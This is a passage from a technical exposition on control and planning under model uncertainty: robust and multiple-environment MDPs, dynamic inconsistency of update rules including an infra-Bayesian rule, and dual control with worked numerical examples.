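The outer sum is over actions and the inner sum is over next states. Each set P(s) must also be convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of its members. If p in the road example could only be 0.2 or 0.8, a policy that inferred p from past results could do better over repeated trips than any fixed mixture of actions.

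The controller rarely has to mix many actions. Grand-Clément shows that it needs at most one more action than there are independent unknowns in the state, so a single unknown p requires at most two actions. Randomised policies can still be awkward in practice. For example, a doctor might find it hard to explain to a patient why a random number determined the treatment.

### Transitions that are linked across states

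One unknown quantity often affects several states. Suppose a route passes through two states, earning 10 with probability p in the first and 10 with probability 1 − p in the second, where p is between 0.6 and 0.9. Without discounting, the route's expected total is 10 for every p. A rectangular set also allows p to be 0.6 in the first state and 0.9 in the second, which reduces the total to 6 + 1 = 7. No system in the original set has this combination. If another route earned a certain 8, a planner using the rectangular set would choose it and earn 2 less in expectation under every possible value of p.

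Planning with the link intact is harder because there may be no single best action for each state. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one unknown probability affects two states, and its worst value is 1 for one state and 0 for the other. If the system is equally likely to start in either state, the best policy guarantees 0.25, compared with 0 if the planner treats the states as independent. But that policy is no longer the best if the system always starts in the second state. The robust Bellman equation cannot represent this dependence because it computes each state's value without regard to where the system starts.

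For general ambiguity sets, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors, which is based on the classic hard problem of deciding whether a round trip along one-way roads can visit every city on a map exactly once.

In the proof, each city is a state, and the system moves along the roads with unknown probabilities. The controller has no choices and earns 1 whenever the system is in the starting city. For every city, the probabilities of moving there from all the cities must add up to 1. This rule links the transitions out of different cities and implies that the average time to return to the start cannot exceed the number of cities. The controller earns least if every return takes exactly as many steps as there are cities, which is possible only if the round trip exists.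 An efficient method for finding the worst case would therefore solve the round-trip problem.

Grand-Clément notes that finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard even with two candidate sets of transition probabilities. Unknown rewards are much easier to handle, because the expected total is linear in the rewards. When the transition probabilities are known and the list of possible rewards is finite, a linear program finds the best worst-case policy.

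If the ambiguity set is rectangular, finding the worst case is an ordinary MDP in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities in each state to minimise the total reward. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the worst case of a fixed policy can be useful in itself. Researchers have used it to compare two guidelines for colorectal cancer screening. The paper also proves that only sets that are rectangular by state, or by state and action, allow a Bellman equation for every choice of rewards. A designer who wants to keep links between the transition probabilities of different states must therefore restrict the rewards, accept an approximation or use a method built for one kind of link.

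### Whether worst-case planning is too cautious

Critics of robust MDPs argue that the worst case is often too improbable to be worth planning for. Suppose a plan has ten stages, each of which earns a reward of 10 on success. Each stage has succeeded in 60 of 80 trials, so the estimated total is 75. Hoeffding intervals that jointly cover all ten success probabilities with 95 per cent confidence extend 0.19 below the estimates. The rectangular worst case is therefore about 56, which requires all ten estimates to be 0.19 too high. Applying the same inequality directly to the average of the ten probabilities gives a lower limit of about 70 at the same confidence, and the difference of 14 comes entirely from the shape of the set.

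Planning with the estimates alone is biased in the other direction. An optimiser picks the action with the highest estimated value, and that estimate is often too high by chance. Ou and Bi call this the optimizer's curse and warn that in sequential problems the error persists through the whole planning period. Some caution is therefore needed just to correct the bias, but this does not justify an arbitrarily large ambiguity set.

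One reply to the critics is to keep the maximin rule and improve the ambiguity set. According to Ou and Bi, early robust MDPs used sets with flat faces, which could represent statistical uncertainty badly and led to excessive caution. Later sets instead contain only probabilities within a given statistical distance of the estimates. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) go further and let all the actions in a state share one budget for estimation errors.

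Suppose the safe action is unavailable and the controller has two risky actions, each with an estimated success probability of 0.75 and an interval from 0.6 to 0.9. If both probabilities can be 0.6 at once, the guarantee is −2 for any mixture of the actions. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, limiting their sum to a shared budget of about 0.21 gives the same confidence as the two intervals together. Under this budget, committing to one action exposes the controller to the full 0.21 and lowers the guarantee to −3.9. Choosing each action half the time halves the effect of the error and raises the guarantee to −0.7.

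Planning with such sets used to be slow because each update had to find the best mixture of actions against the worst distribution. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann replace this with a simpler calculation, which finds the smallest error that would lower each action's value to a given target. If these errors together fit within the budget, the worst distribution can reduce the controller's value to that target. The guaranteed value is the lowest target for which the errors fit. In the example, lowering both actions to −0.7 uses 0.106 of the budget for each.

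Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann report that their algorithms are several orders of magnitude faster than commercial optimisation software on synthetic and standard benchmark problems. The algorithms are also often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP. An earlier shortcut was almost as fast as ordinary planning, but it allowed "probabilities" that were negative or did not add up to 1. Ho and colleagues point out that planning for these impossible cases can make the policy too cautious.

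A second reply is to use non-rectangular sets. In the ten-stage plan, a designer could assume that at most two stages differ from their estimates. If the probability at each of those two stages could fall to 0.6, the worst case would be 72. The designer would have to justify this assumption from knowledge of the system, since the separate intervals do not support it.

Another type of non-rectangular set lets many states depend on a few shared factors, with each transition distribution a fixed weighted average of them. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that if rewards do not depend on the next state, a policy's worst-case value over this set is the same as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. A shift in a factor towards worse next states harms every state that depends on it, so the worst cases for different states do not conflict, unlike those on the route with probabilities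 p and 1 − p. Factor models may still reduce caution indirectly, because states that share a factor can pool their data, which makes the set smaller.

Critics can also reject maximin itself and use minimax regret, as in the first section. For p between 0.6 and 0.9, the safe action's largest regret is 4, at p = 0.9, and the risky action's is 5, at p = 0.6. If the controller must choose one action outright, minimax regret therefore also selects the safe one. But if the upper end stays at 0.9, minimax regret switches to the risky action once the lower end exceeds 0.633, while maximin switches only above 0.767. If the controller may randomise, it takes the risky action with probability 4/9, which reduces the largest regret to 2.2.

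Minimax regret gives a weaker guarantee on expected value. With an interval from 0.65 to 0.9, it selects the risky action outright, although that action's expected value could be as low as −0.5. This may be reasonable when rewards are money and the decision recurs, but not when a low value means injury. Regret is also harder to plan with over many steps. It compares each policy with the best policy for the same model over the whole run, so the planner cannot work out the worst case separately for each state, and the robust Bellman equation no longer applies.

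Maximin policies can be needlessly cautious. Grand-Clément describes a problem with two candidate models in which one policy earns 1 under both, while another earns 1 under the first and 2 under the second. Each guarantees 1, so both are optimal under maximin, and an algorithm may return the inferior one. An algorithm can avoid this by choosing, among the policies with the best guarantee, the one with the highest total across the models.

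## Policies and update rules for one fixed but unknown model

With a convex rectangular ambiguity set, a robust MDP gives the same guarantee whether the transition probabilities stay fixed or change at every step. This makes planning easier, but it also means a controller gains nothing by remembering what has happened. When a part breaks and stays broken, a single unknown model governs every later transition. Each transition is then evidence about that model, and a policy that uses this evidence can often give a better guarantee.

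### Fixed models and changing models

The scalar system x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t) shows how much this difference matters. Suppose that nature, the imagined opponent of the previous section, can choose a new a between −D and D at every step. It can then always choose a = D or a = −D so that a x has the same sign as the input. With a disturbance of size 1 and the same sign, the next state is at least D|x| + 1 from zero. Starting from x = 0, nature can drive the state to a distance of at least 1, then 1 + D, then 1 + D + D², and so on. These distances stay bounded only if D is below 1, in which case they approach 1/(1 − D). A controller that applies no input achieves the same bound, so no other controller can improve on it.

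If a is constant, the midpoint rule described earlier limits the peak to 1 + D for every D.

| D | Best guaranteed peak if a can change at every step | Best guaranteed peak if a is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.99 |
| 3 | none | 4 |

Ho concludes that the entire benefit of adapting to large uncertainty comes from being able to identify the parameter.

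Grand-Clément proves a similar result for MDPs. If nature can choose new transition probabilities at every step after seeing the current state, there is an optimal policy that does not depend on the history. Links between the probabilities in different states also stop mattering, because the ambiguity set gives the same guarantee as the smallest set that contains it and is rectangular by state.

The earlier example of two roads, where only one is open and taking it pays 10, shows the difference. If the same road stays open, a controller can choose by coin toss on the first trip and learn which road to take from then on. Over ten trips, it can guarantee an expected total of 5 + 9 × 10 = 95. If the open road can change between trips, the controller has to toss the coin every time and can guarantee an expected total of only 50.

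The assumption matters even when the controller has no choices to make. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a system with two states earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. One model always sends it to the first state and the other to the second, and nature may also mix the two. If nature can change the mixture at every step, it can make the system alternate between the states and earn nothing. If nature has to keep one mixture and the discount factor is 0.9, the system earns about 5 in the worst case.

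Policies generally need no memory when nature can change the model, but there is an exception. If nature has to choose before it sees the current state, a policy that changes over time can do better than any policy that does not. Grand-Clément gives an example where a policy that changes over time guarantees 5/16, while the best policy that does not guarantees 3/10. Nature is unsure of the state only at the first step, so the controller randomizes its actions differently at that step. The controller uses the time step to do this and learns nothing about the model.

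A guarantee that holds however the model changes also holds if the model never changes. Wrongly assuming that the model can change therefore reduces performance but not safety, whereas wrongly assuming that it is constant can lead the controller to rule out the true model, as it did for the spring with falling damping. But Raskin and Sankur (2018), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, object that guarantees against changing models tend to be far too pessimistic because they do not use the controller's observations.

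### One policy for several candidate models

Raskin and Sankur propose the multiple-environment MDP instead. It is a finite list of MDPs that have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities p₁, …, p_k. One of them is true throughout, and the controller does not know which. The task is to find a single policy σ such that

Pr(σ achieves the goal in model i) ≥ α_i for every i from 1 to k

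where α_i is the required probability of success in model i. The policy may use the whole history. Raskin and Sankur give the example of a treatment guideline for two groups of patients who respond differently, when doctors cannot diagnose which group a patient belongs to. The treatment can still depend on how the patient reacts.

*Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) gives a small example with three models. The controller can test the system with two actions, and the system responds by either switching between two states or staying where it is. The controller must then guess the model, and only a correct guess reaches the target.

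| True model | Response to question 1 | Response to question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | switch | switch |
| 2 | stay | switch |
| 3 | stay | stay |

A winning policy asks question 1 and guesses model 1 if the system switches. Otherwise it asks question 2, then guesses model 2 if the system switches and model 3 if it stays. The controller needs to remember what it asked and where the system was before, because the current state alone doesn't determine the right guess.

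The controller can do this by keeping a list J of surviving models. When action a takes the system from state s to state s′, the new list is

J′ = { i in J : p_i(s, a, s′) > 0 }

This is the falsification test from the first section, applied to transitions instead of disturbances. The true model never changes, so a model removed from the list never returns.

If every model allows the same transitions, no observed transition can rule a model out, and the controller has to rely on frequencies. Suppose a test comes out red with probability 0.6 under model A and 0.4 under model B, and the controller can repeat it any number of times before guessing. By Hoeffding's inequality, guessing by majority is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time after 231 tests and at most 0.01 per cent after 461. The controller can bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to one but can never reach it. Raskin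 and Sankur prove that, with two models, memory of the order of (1/η²) log(1/ε) is enough to win with probability 1 − ε whenever such success is possible, where η is the smallest nonzero difference between the models' probabilities.

Sometimes no controller with finite memory can achieve the best possible result. Suppose each attempt at the test has a 10 per cent chance of ending the testing, after which the controller must guess the model. The best policy is to guess the model that makes the observed results more likely, so the controller has to know whether red or blue has come up more often. With a coin toss to settle ties, this policy is right about 69 per cent of the time under either model. A controller that remembers only the last result is right 59 per cent of the time. A larger memory narrows the gap, but one colour's lead can exceed what any fixed memory can record, and the controller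 will then misjudge some sequences. Raskin and Sankur prove that no finite memory is enough in an example with the same structure. They also show that finite memory can come arbitrarily close to the best result.

### Deciding whether a winning policy exists

A policy wins with probability one if the probability of failure is zero in every model. It wins with certainty if no possible sequence of events leads to failure. Someone who tosses a coin until it lands heads succeeds with probability one, but not with certainty, because an endless run of tails is possible. Raskin and Sankur note that the two conditions are equivalent when the goal is never to leave a set of safe states. Any failure would happen after a finite number of steps, so it would have a positive probability.

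The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a policy exists that wins with probability one. It draws on results collected and extended in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024). The last column is for partially observable MDPs, a more general class in which the controller does not see the whole state. A Rabin goal constrains which states the system visits infinitely often.

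| Goal | Fixed number of models | Any number of models | Partially observable MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Stay in safe states | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Rabin goal | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory to solve, but probably a lot of time. Staying safe with probability one is equivalent to staying safe with certainty, so the second row applies to both.

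Multiple-environment MDPs are easier than the general class because the list of surviving models can only shrink. With twenty models, there are more than a million possible lists of survivors, but any single history can shorten the list at most 19 times. The algorithm of van der Vegt and colleagues works through these shrinking lists recursively, so it never stores them all at once. The memory needed to write down the winning policy can still grow exponentially with the number of models. Their practical version of the algorithm, which uses more memory, was faster on benchmark problems than tools made for partially observable MDPs.

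The problem is harder when the required probability is below one. Raskin and Sankur show that it is then NP-hard, even with only two models and no loops except at states the system never leaves. So a designer who wants such a guarantee after an alarm has good reason to keep both the list of models and the planning problem small.

### When an update reverses a plan

The policies above specify in advance what to do after every possible history. A controller that replans as data arrive must first update its set of models. For probability models, this set is often a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. If each distribution covers a whole history, averaging two of them is equivalent to picking one at random at the start and keeping it. Convexity therefore doesn't allow the model to change later.

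The most obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each model separately and then choose by maximin again. This can reverse a plan that was optimal before the data arrived. In an invented example, a warning light comes on with probability 0.5 under model A and 0.25 under model B. If it stays off, the controller's reward is 10 under A and 2 under B, whatever it does. If it comes on, the controller must either repair or continue. The reward for repairing is 0 under A, where nothing is wrong, and 8 under B, while the reward for continuing is 6 under A and 4 under B.

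| Decision | Expected reward under A | Expected reward under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the light: plan to repair if it comes on | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Before the light: plan to continue if it comes on | 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| After the light comes on: repair | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| After the light comes on: continue | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The controller plans to repair if the light comes on, then abandons the plan when it does. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. If the controller may randomise after the light comes on, it repairs only one time in five. Before the light comes on, B is the worst case because it yields so little when the light stays off, and repairing improves the result under B. Once the light is on, the controller no longer counts the 10 that A would have yielded if the light had stayed off, and A becomes the worst case for repairing.

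Beissner and Zierhut (2022), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, compare this way of updating with a maximum-likelihood rule, which keeps only the models that gave the observation the highest probability. In the example, that rule keeps A and discards B, so the controller also decides to continue. According to earlier work they cite, no rule that only selects models and applies Bayes' rule to them can guarantee dynamic consistency under maximin.

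The inconsistency comes partly from maximin. Beissner and Zierhut study people who prefer one plan to another only if it is better under every model. For such preferences, updating each model separately does guarantee consistency, and it is the only rule that does. In the example, continuing is better under A and repairing is better under B, both before and after the light, so these people never prefer either plan to the other.

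Updating each model separately has another drawback, called dilation, in which new information makes a known probability uncertain. Beissner and Zierhut describe four possible outcomes with probabilities η/2, 1/4, 1/4 and (1 − η)/2, where η can be anything from 0 to 1. The second outcome has probability exactly 1/4. After learning that one of the first two outcomes occurred, its probability becomes 1/(1 + 2η), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. The maximum-likelihood rule avoids this by keeping only η = 1, which gives 1/3. However, the rule can discard a dangerous model because another one fits the data very slightly better.

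Both problems disappear if the set is rectangular. In the warning-light example, the worst case can then combine the light's probability under one model with the payoffs under the other, separately for each branch. The worst payoff is always 2 when the light stays off, and when it comes on, 0 for repairing and 4 for continuing. From the start, the controller plans to continue if the light comes on, which guarantees an expected payoff of 2.5, and it keeps to that plan. Beissner and Zierhut prove that a set is rectangular exactly when updating every model gives the same result as updating only the most likely ones or only the least likely ones.

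This consistency comes with a lower guarantee. Planning to repair guarantees 3.5 under the two original models, but enlarging the set leads the controller to a plan that guarantees 1 less. The enlarged set also allows switches between surviving models at each step, so the controller ignores a long run of results that favours one of them. As with linked states in the previous section, rectangularity is therefore a poor assumption when a single broken part affects every branch.

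### Keeping account of branches that did not occur

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that originated in AI alignment research, has an update rule that avoids the reversal without enlarging the set. After an observation E, the rule keeps two numbers for each model i in addition to the usual conditional probabilities. One is the probability P_i(E) that the model gave to the observation. The other, b_i, is the expected reward that the plan would have earned on the branches that did not occur, multiplied by the probability of those branches. The controller then chooses the action a that maximises

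min over i of [ P_i(E) × (expected reward under model i after E and a) + b_i ]

When the warning light comes on, model A has a weight of 0.5 and b = 0.5 × 10 = 5. Model B has a weight of 0.25 and b = 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Repairing scores 0.5 × 0 + 5 = 5 under A and 0.25 × 8 + 1.5 = 3.5 under B. Continuing scores 8 and 2.5. These scores are the same as before the light came on, so the controller still repairs.

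The weights alone would not be enough. Without b, continuing would score 3 under A and 1 under B, and repairing would score 0 under A and 2 under B. The controller would continue, and B would be the worst case for that choice partly because it had given the observation a low probability, so poor predictions would increase a model's influence.

Infra-Bayesianism has a broader purpose than consistency. A Bayesian learner usually needs one of its hypotheses to describe the environment exactly. This is unrealistic if the environment is the whole world, which contains the learner and may contain other systems more complex than it. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a credal set that describes only part of the environment. For example, it might specify that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and leave the others unrestricted. The true environment has to lie in one of these sets, but the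 learner doesn't need a precise model that matches it.

This combines the two assumptions from the start of the section. The true hypothesis stays fixed, so the controller can learn it. Whatever that hypothesis leaves open may change at every step, and the controller plans for the worst case. For example, past tosses of a coin help to predict future ones if nature picks the coin's bias once, but not if nature can change it before every toss.

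The controller can also give each hypothesis a prior probability and score each action by the sum of its worst cases under the hypotheses, weighted by those probabilities. This rule is less pessimistic than maximin over everything imaginable. Suppose a hypothesis with a prior of 5 per cent allows anything to happen, and its worst case is 0 whatever the controller does. It adds the same amount to every action's score, so it doesn't affect the choice. If some action would slightly improve that worst case, the hypothesis favours that action, but its low prior limits how much the controller will sacrifice for the improvement.

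### What regret bounds can guarantee

Infra-Bayesian theory measures learning by regret. A policy's regret under a given hypothesis is the worst-case reward of the best policy for that hypothesis minus the policy's own worst-case reward. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies makes the average regret per step approach zero under every hypothesis in the class as the discount factor approaches 1. If a countable class is learnable, then for any prior that gives every hypothesis in it a positive probability, the optimal policies also learn the class.

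The guarantee is weaker for hypotheses that seemed unlikely at first. If the regret averaged over the prior is 0.01, the regret under a hypothesis with a prior probability of 5 per cent could be as high as 0.2. Some classes are not learnable. If the controller in the three-model example had to guess without asking questions, and could never correct a wrong guess, every policy would fail at least two thirds of the time under some model.

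Low regret does not guarantee safety. Ho proves in the 2026 preprint that a bound on regret does not limit the worst peak of the scalar system. A single large spike adds a fixed amount to the total loss, so its effect on the average disappears over a long run. A vanishing average regret would therefore not show that a controller keeps a reactor below its temperature limit just after an alarm. Ho also proves that the best possible peak does not ensure low regret. The midpoint controller, for example, can leave a small deviation uncorrected forever, as described earlier.

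### Choosing an update rule

Updating each model separately is usually the right choice for hard limits. The tube controllers described earlier require every surviving model to stay within the limits on every branch, so a good result on one branch cannot make up for a violation on another. The reversal in the warning-light example arises because maximin over expected rewards allows such compensation, so it does not affect these controllers' plans. The rule also takes little computation, since it needs no record of what might have happened otherwise.

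The infra-Bayesian rule is better suited to a controller that aims for high total expected reward and has to follow a plan through many observations. It preserves the original plan's guarantee, which was 3.5 in the example instead of 2.5. But calculating b requires the reward function and the plan for every other branch. The rule can also be hard to defend to the people affected. After the light comes on, the controller accepts a reward of 0 under model A because the reward under A would have been high if the light had stayed off. If 0 represents an injury, most people would want the controller to consider only the situation it is in. A supporter of the rule could reply that an operator who knew in advance that the controller would change plans would want to lock in the original one.

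This argument for consistency assumes that the models were already in the set when the controller made its plan. If an alarm forces the controller to widen its model class, the old plan did not cover the new models, and they have no values of b. The controller then has to make a new maximin plan, and the infra-Bayesian rule can keep it consistent only from then on.

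## Deciding between caution and probing

In the three-model example of the previous section, the controller could test the system without controlling it any less well. Testing usually does make control worse, because the controller has to test with the same inputs that keep the system running. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum posed this problem in 1960 and named it dual control. *Model Predictive Control with Active Learning under Model Uncertainty* (Heirung, Paulson and colleagues, 2018) summarises his argument that an optimal input has a directing effect, which steers the state, and a probing effect, which produces informative data. A probe is an input that the controller chooses at least partly because the result will distinguish surviving models. Caution means choosing smaller or safer inputs because the model is uncertain.

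Probing is possible only if inputs have a dual effect, meaning that they change both the state and what the controller will later know about the system. In the running example, x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t), the input u(t) changes the next state, x(t+1). Transitions from larger states narrow the range of a more, so the input also affects how much the controller can learn from the following transition.

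In the 1970s, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse defined a second-order dual effect as one in which past inputs change the covariance of the estimation error, according to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026). They concluded that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence (acting on the best estimate as if it were exact) is optimal exactly when there is no such effect. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in half of the proof, and a counterexample in which certainty equivalence is optimal even though inputs do affect the covariance. So a dual effect makes probing possible, but not necessarily worthwhile.

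### Planning over states and knowledge

To weigh a probe properly, the planner has to treat knowledge as part of the state. Heirung and colleagues use the hyperstate ξ, the joint probability distribution of the system's state and unknown parameters given all the data so far. The lowest expected cost from step k onwards then satisfies a Bellman equation:

J_k(ξ_k) = min over u of E[ ℓ(x_k, u) + J_{k+1}(ξ_{k+1}) ]

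Here ℓ is the cost of the current step, and the expectation uses ξ_k. The next hyperstate depends on the input, so the equation already includes the value of information and needs no separate reward for exploring. An input with a higher immediate cost can be optimal if the knowledge it leads to reduces later costs by more.

Solving this equation is rarely practical because the hyperstate is usually too large. If the only unknown is which of two candidate models is correct, the controller's knowledge is a single probability. But *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a measurement that is a weighted sum of n inputs plus Gaussian noise, with unknown weights. The controller's knowledge then consists of n means and n(n + 1)/2 variances and covariances, or 20 numbers for five weights. A grid with ten values for each number would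 have 10²⁰ points.

The theory is incomplete even for this simple problem. Earlier exact results required bounded inputs and costs. Wang and colleagues remove that restriction and prove that value iteration converges, but only after replacing the Gaussian surprise in each measurement with a discrete random variable of the same mean and variance. They leave open how closely the solution to this modified problem matches the solution to the original.

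Practical controllers therefore use approximations. In *Perspectives on Stochastic Predictive Control with Autonomous Model Adaptation*, Heirung and Mesbah distinguish implicit methods, which solve the Bellman equation approximately, from explicit methods, which add probing to an easier planning problem. They tested an explicit method on a system with two possible scalar models, one stable and one unstable, whose inputs acted in opposite directions. The method's average cost was almost identical to that of the numerical solution, and it computed inputs several orders of magnitude faster. They note that its performance on systems of practical size is still unverified.

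### How caution perpetuates itself

A controller that updates its model but ignores the dual effect learns passively, from whatever data its ordinary inputs happen to produce. Suppose that the state follows x(t+1) = x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), where w has mean 0 and variance 1. The controller's estimate of b has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.5. The input that minimises the expected square of the next state is

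u = −0.5x / (0.5² + 1.5²) = −0.2x

Certainty equivalence would give u = −2x, ten times as much. Caution is reasonable because, if b is 2, the larger input moves the state from 1 to −3. But from x = 1, the cautious input reduces the variance of the estimate only from 2.25 to 2.06, while the larger one reduces it to 0.23. Uncertainty about b will therefore justify nearly as much caution at the next step.

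If b also drifts, the uncertainty can grow faster than these data reduce it. Heirung and Mesbah describe the resulting loop, in which large uncertainty leads to very small inputs, which produce so little information that the uncertainty grows further. In an extreme case, the controller practically stops acting, which engineers call controller turn-off.

A controller that performs well can also stop learning. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) notes that nearly optimal control of a linear system with quadratic costs does not provide enough data to identify the dynamics. If the controller always applies u = −kx, its data constrain only the combination a − kb, as in the earlier two-parameter example. Feedback can also hide a fault. Heirung and Mesbah warn that a controller may compensate for the fault's effects while the underlying damage gets worse.

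A cautious controller cannot learn whether its caution is justified if the safe action provides no relevant data. In the risky-or-safe example, the risky action succeeds with probability p, yielding 10 on success and −20 on failure, and the safe action always yields 3. A controller that always takes the safe action learns nothing about p, so it never gets evidence that could justify changing its choice.

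### The value of a trial

Suppose p is either 0.6 or 0.9, with equal probability, and stays constant. The risky action is worth −2 on average if p is 0.6 and 7 if p is 0.9. Its expected value is 2.5, so trying it once yields 0.5 less on average than the safe action.

The first trial succeeds with probability 0.75. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the probability that p is 0.9 to

(0.5 × 0.9) / 0.75 = 0.6

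The risky action is then worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × (−2) = 3.4, which is 0.4 more than the safe one. A failure lowers the risky action's value to −0.2, and the controller returns to the safe action. The trial therefore gains 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 on average for each later step, which offsets its expected loss if at least two steps remain after it.

This calculation lets the controller learn only from the first trial, although every further risky action also provides evidence. To include that evidence, let q be the probability that p is 0.9, and let V_n(q) be the best expected total over the next n steps:

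V_n(q) = max{ 3 + V_{n−1}(q), 9q − 2 + s V_{n−1}(q⁺) + (1 − s) V_{n−1}(q⁻) }

The first option is the safe action, which leaves q unchanged. The second is the risky action, which succeeds with probability s = 0.6 + 0.3q and changes q to q⁺ after a success or q⁻ after a failure. This is the Bellman equation over knowledge, written for rewards instead of costs, and is easy to solve here because q is a single number.

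When there are ten steps, the solution is to try the risky action and return permanently to the safe one if any of the first three trials fails. If all three succeed, the controller continues with the risky action until the second failure. The table compares this plan with simpler ones. A controller that knew p could expect a total of 30 when p is 0.6 and 70 when p is 0.9. The last column gives each plan's larger shortfall from these two totals.

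| Plan for ten steps | Expected total if p = 0.6 | Expected total if p = 0.9 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 30 | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Always risky | −20 | 70 | 25 | 50 |
| Try once, then decide for good | −2 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 32 |
| Solution of the Bellman equation | 15.3 | 60.4 | 37.9 | 14.7 |

Including later evidence raises the expected gain over the safe plan from 2.2 to 7.9. A passive Bayesian controller with the same probabilities would gain nothing, because at each step it compares only 2.5 with 3 and takes the safe action.

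A maximin controller never tries the risky action either, however long the horizon. If p is 0.6, each trial loses 5 on average, and whatever the controller learns can only help it return to the safe action. Taking the safe action throughout therefore gives the best guarantee. Memory doesn't help here, although it did in the example with two roads, where the first trip revealed the open road with no extra loss.

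Minimax regret selected the safe action when the controller had to make a single outright choice, but it favours trying when the run is longer. Over ten steps, the largest regret is 40 for always playing safe and 14.7 for the Bellman plan. If p is 0.9, each additional step adds 4 to the regret of never trying, so over a long horizon that regret exceeds the loss from a few trials.

Optimal probing can still end in a mistake. If p is 0.9, there is a 27 per cent chance that one of the first three trials fails, after which the controller wrongly takes the safe action for the rest of the run. The plan also depends on the prior. With a prior probability of 0.2 that p is 0.9 and nine steps to go, the controller would never have tried the risky action.

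### Probing against worst-case disturbances

Minimax regret and Bayesian averaging both allow later gains to make up for the cost of a trial. If the aim is to limit the largest deviation of the state, later gains cannot compensate for a large spike. In the scalar system with known input gain, disturbances of at most 1 and a between −D and D, the midpoint controller described earlier guarantees a peak of 1 + D from rest without any deliberate probing. Ho proves that if D is at least 1, an initial probe of size h raises the best possible guarantee to

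1 + (1 + h)D

For D = 3 and h = 1, the peak rises from 4 to 7. The probe and a disturbance of 1 in the same direction take the state from 0 to 2. This transition still reveals nothing about a, because it starts from zero. If a is 3 or −3, whichever adds to the controller's second input, the next state is at least 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 away from zero. A controller that returns to the midpoint rule after the probe keeps the state within 7 of zero, so the penalty is exactly 3.

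The probe improves the data because the second transition starts from 2 instead of 1, which limits a to a window of width 1 instead of 2. But the controller can use this information only after the spike. A probe is less dangerous once other transitions have narrowed the surviving set. If an interval of length 1 is left, the same probe from x = 0 can cause a peak of at most 2, compared with the 4 that the controller could not rule out at the start.

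Many designs separate learning from control completely by exciting the system for a while, estimating its parameters and then freezing the controller. Ho proves that if D is at least 1, any deterministic design that eventually freezes its gain has a worst-case peak of at least 1 + 2D, which is 7 for D = 3. The proof considers two cases, depending on how large the inputs are while the state is zero.

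If these inputs never exceed 1, the disturbance can cancel each of them. The state then stays at zero, so the controller learns nothing about a and eventually freezes some estimate of it. At least one possible value of a differs from this estimate by D or more. If the controller freezes the estimate 0 and a is 3, a disturbance of 1 can then move the state to 1, and it can grow to 4, 13, 40 and so on without limit. Longer experiments do not help, because the disturbance can cancel those inputs too.

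If some input exceeds 1, the disturbance can add to it and move the state more than 2 away from zero. The controller still has no information about a, so the next deviation can exceed 2D + 1.

A designer could avoid both cases by waiting for the first nonzero state before probing. Ho considers a controller that responds to this state with a probe of size D + 3 and freezes its estimate two steps later. Its peak is finite, but for D = 3 it lies between 19 and 31. The probe must be large to give a precise estimate, but it creates a large state, which the unknown a then multiplies.

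Ho limits these conclusions to peak deviations in a system that starts at rest, where the input can directly cancel any movement and large inputs are not penalized. Starting away from zero does not make probing safer. In the earlier example that started at 4, the best guaranteed peak is 13, and any nonzero first input raises it by at least the size of that input.

### When costs accumulate

In the earlier example with D = 3 and a = 1, the midpoint controller left the state at 0.25 forever. If the loss is the sum of squared deviations, this adds 0.0625 at every step.

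One probe of size 2 would take the state to 2.25 and leave it there for a second step, since the midpoint of the surviving interval is still zero. The transition between those two steps narrows a to between 0.56 and 1.44, whose midpoint is the true value, and the controller can then bring the state to zero. The two steps at 2.25 cost about 10.1, as much as 162 steps at 0.25. Over a longer run the probe reduces the accumulated cost, but it raises the possible peak, because all values of a are still possible when the state reaches 2.25 and the next deviation could be 7.75.

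That comparison uses one favourable case in which the disturbances have stopped. Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, finds an exact worst-case solution for an accumulated quadratic cost, and the optimal controller can probe. Nature may choose disturbances of any size, but the squared disturbances count against it with weight γ². The objective is the expected value of

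Σ ( |x(t)|² − γ² |w(t)|² )

In one dimension, the system is x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t), where a is α or −α and b is 1 or −1. The size α is known, but the signs are not. When past data are sufficient, the controller acts on its estimate as if it were exact. Otherwise it adds a random component to the input.

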